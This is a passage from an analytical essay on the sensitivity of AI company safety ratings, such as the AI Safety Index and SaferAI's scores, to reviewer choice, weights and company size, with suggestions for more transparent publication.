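A rater's choice of experts can also affect its ranking. In the OECD's example, the choice of expert had one of the highest total sensitivity indices. One way to test the AI Safety Index is to leave out one of its seven reviewers at a time and recalculate the ranking, but outsiders can't do this because the institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

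Where scores are close, one reviewer could easily change a company's rank or overall grade. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the institute does not say how many graded each. If four reviewers graded a domain, and one of them raised a company's grade from a D to a D+, that would add 0.3 / 4 / 6 = 0.0125 to the company's overall score. That is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Raising the grade by a full letter would add about 0.04, enough to turn OpenAI's C into a C+.

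The published scores show that reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a company should fail. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 is the average of six domain scores, so those scores add up to about 1.98. Its D- for Information Sharing contributes less than 1.0, so its five Fs must add up to at least 0.95, allowing for rounding. Each F is below 0.7, so at least two must be above zero. No letter grade is worth between 0 and 0.7, so a domain score in that range means that some reviewers gave an F and others gave a higher grade. By the same reasoning, reviewers also split on whether to fail DeepSeek and Z.ai in at least two domains each. The scores don't show who disagreed or by how much.

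Changes in the review panel make it harder to compare editions. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, joined for the 2026 edition. Some changes in rank since the previous edition, such as Meta's rise from sixth to fourth, could therefore reflect the new reviewer rather than what the companies did. A rater could test this by recalculating the scores for both editions using only the reviewers who served on both.

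To make these tests possible, the institute would need to release:

- domain scores to two decimal places, which would settle all the ties between letters
- the number of reviewers who graded each domain
- every reviewer's grades, under a code name that stays the same across domains and editions

The last item could compromise confidentiality, because the institute names its seven reviewers and readers might guess from their expertise who gave which grades. The institute could avoid this by running the tests itself and publishing only the range of ranks each company received. The tests would take little computing time, since Erlikhman and Erlikhman's whole audit of 167 countries runs in a few minutes on a laptop.

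Even the institute could not easily test the effect of a single indicator, because reviewers grade whole domains and give no separate marks for, say, answering the survey or publishing a system prompt. To find out how much the survey raised companies' grades, the institute would have to ask some reviewers to grade the same companies without seeing the survey replies.

SaferAI's published marks and weights are much easier to test, and they show that Anthropic's first place is sensitive to the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point overall, but OpenAI scores seven points higher on risk analysis. Raising the weight on risk analysis from 25% to 35% and reducing the other three weights equally would put OpenAI first.

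### A stable ranking can still measure size

Foster and colleagues calculated the share of country pairs whose order no weights could reverse. It was 70% for the 2004 Human Development Index, but only 6.5% for the 2008 Index of Economic Freedom and 1.5% for a ten-part version of the 2008 Environmental Performance Index. They attribute such differences mainly to how closely an index's components rise and fall together. The share for the AI Safety Index is at least 50%.

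A high share is reassuring only if the components agree because they all measure safety. If every indicator instead rose in step with headcount, each company would keep the same rank in every stability test, even though the scorecard ranked companies only by headcount.

Recording each run's correlation with size guards against this. A rater can use that correlation, instead of a company's rank, as the result Y in the sensitivity analysis. The indices then show which choices strengthen or weaken the link with size. If the correlation is high in every run, none of the choices tested is responsible, and the rater has to examine the indicators or find out whether larger companies are safer.

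The rater should choose the method for reasons unrelated to the results, ideally before seeing any, and use the other runs to show how much the results depend on that choice. Searching the runs for the lowest correlation and publishing that version would be a mistake, because it could be the least accurate.

The analysis also covers only the choices that the rater thinks to list. The most important choice in testing SaferAI's ratings for size bias was whether to include companies that never published a framework. A list limited to weights would have missed this choice, which determined whether the scores tracked market value but did not change the order of the twelve rated companies. The list should also include the rules for selecting companies, treating blanks and deciding which documents count as evidence.
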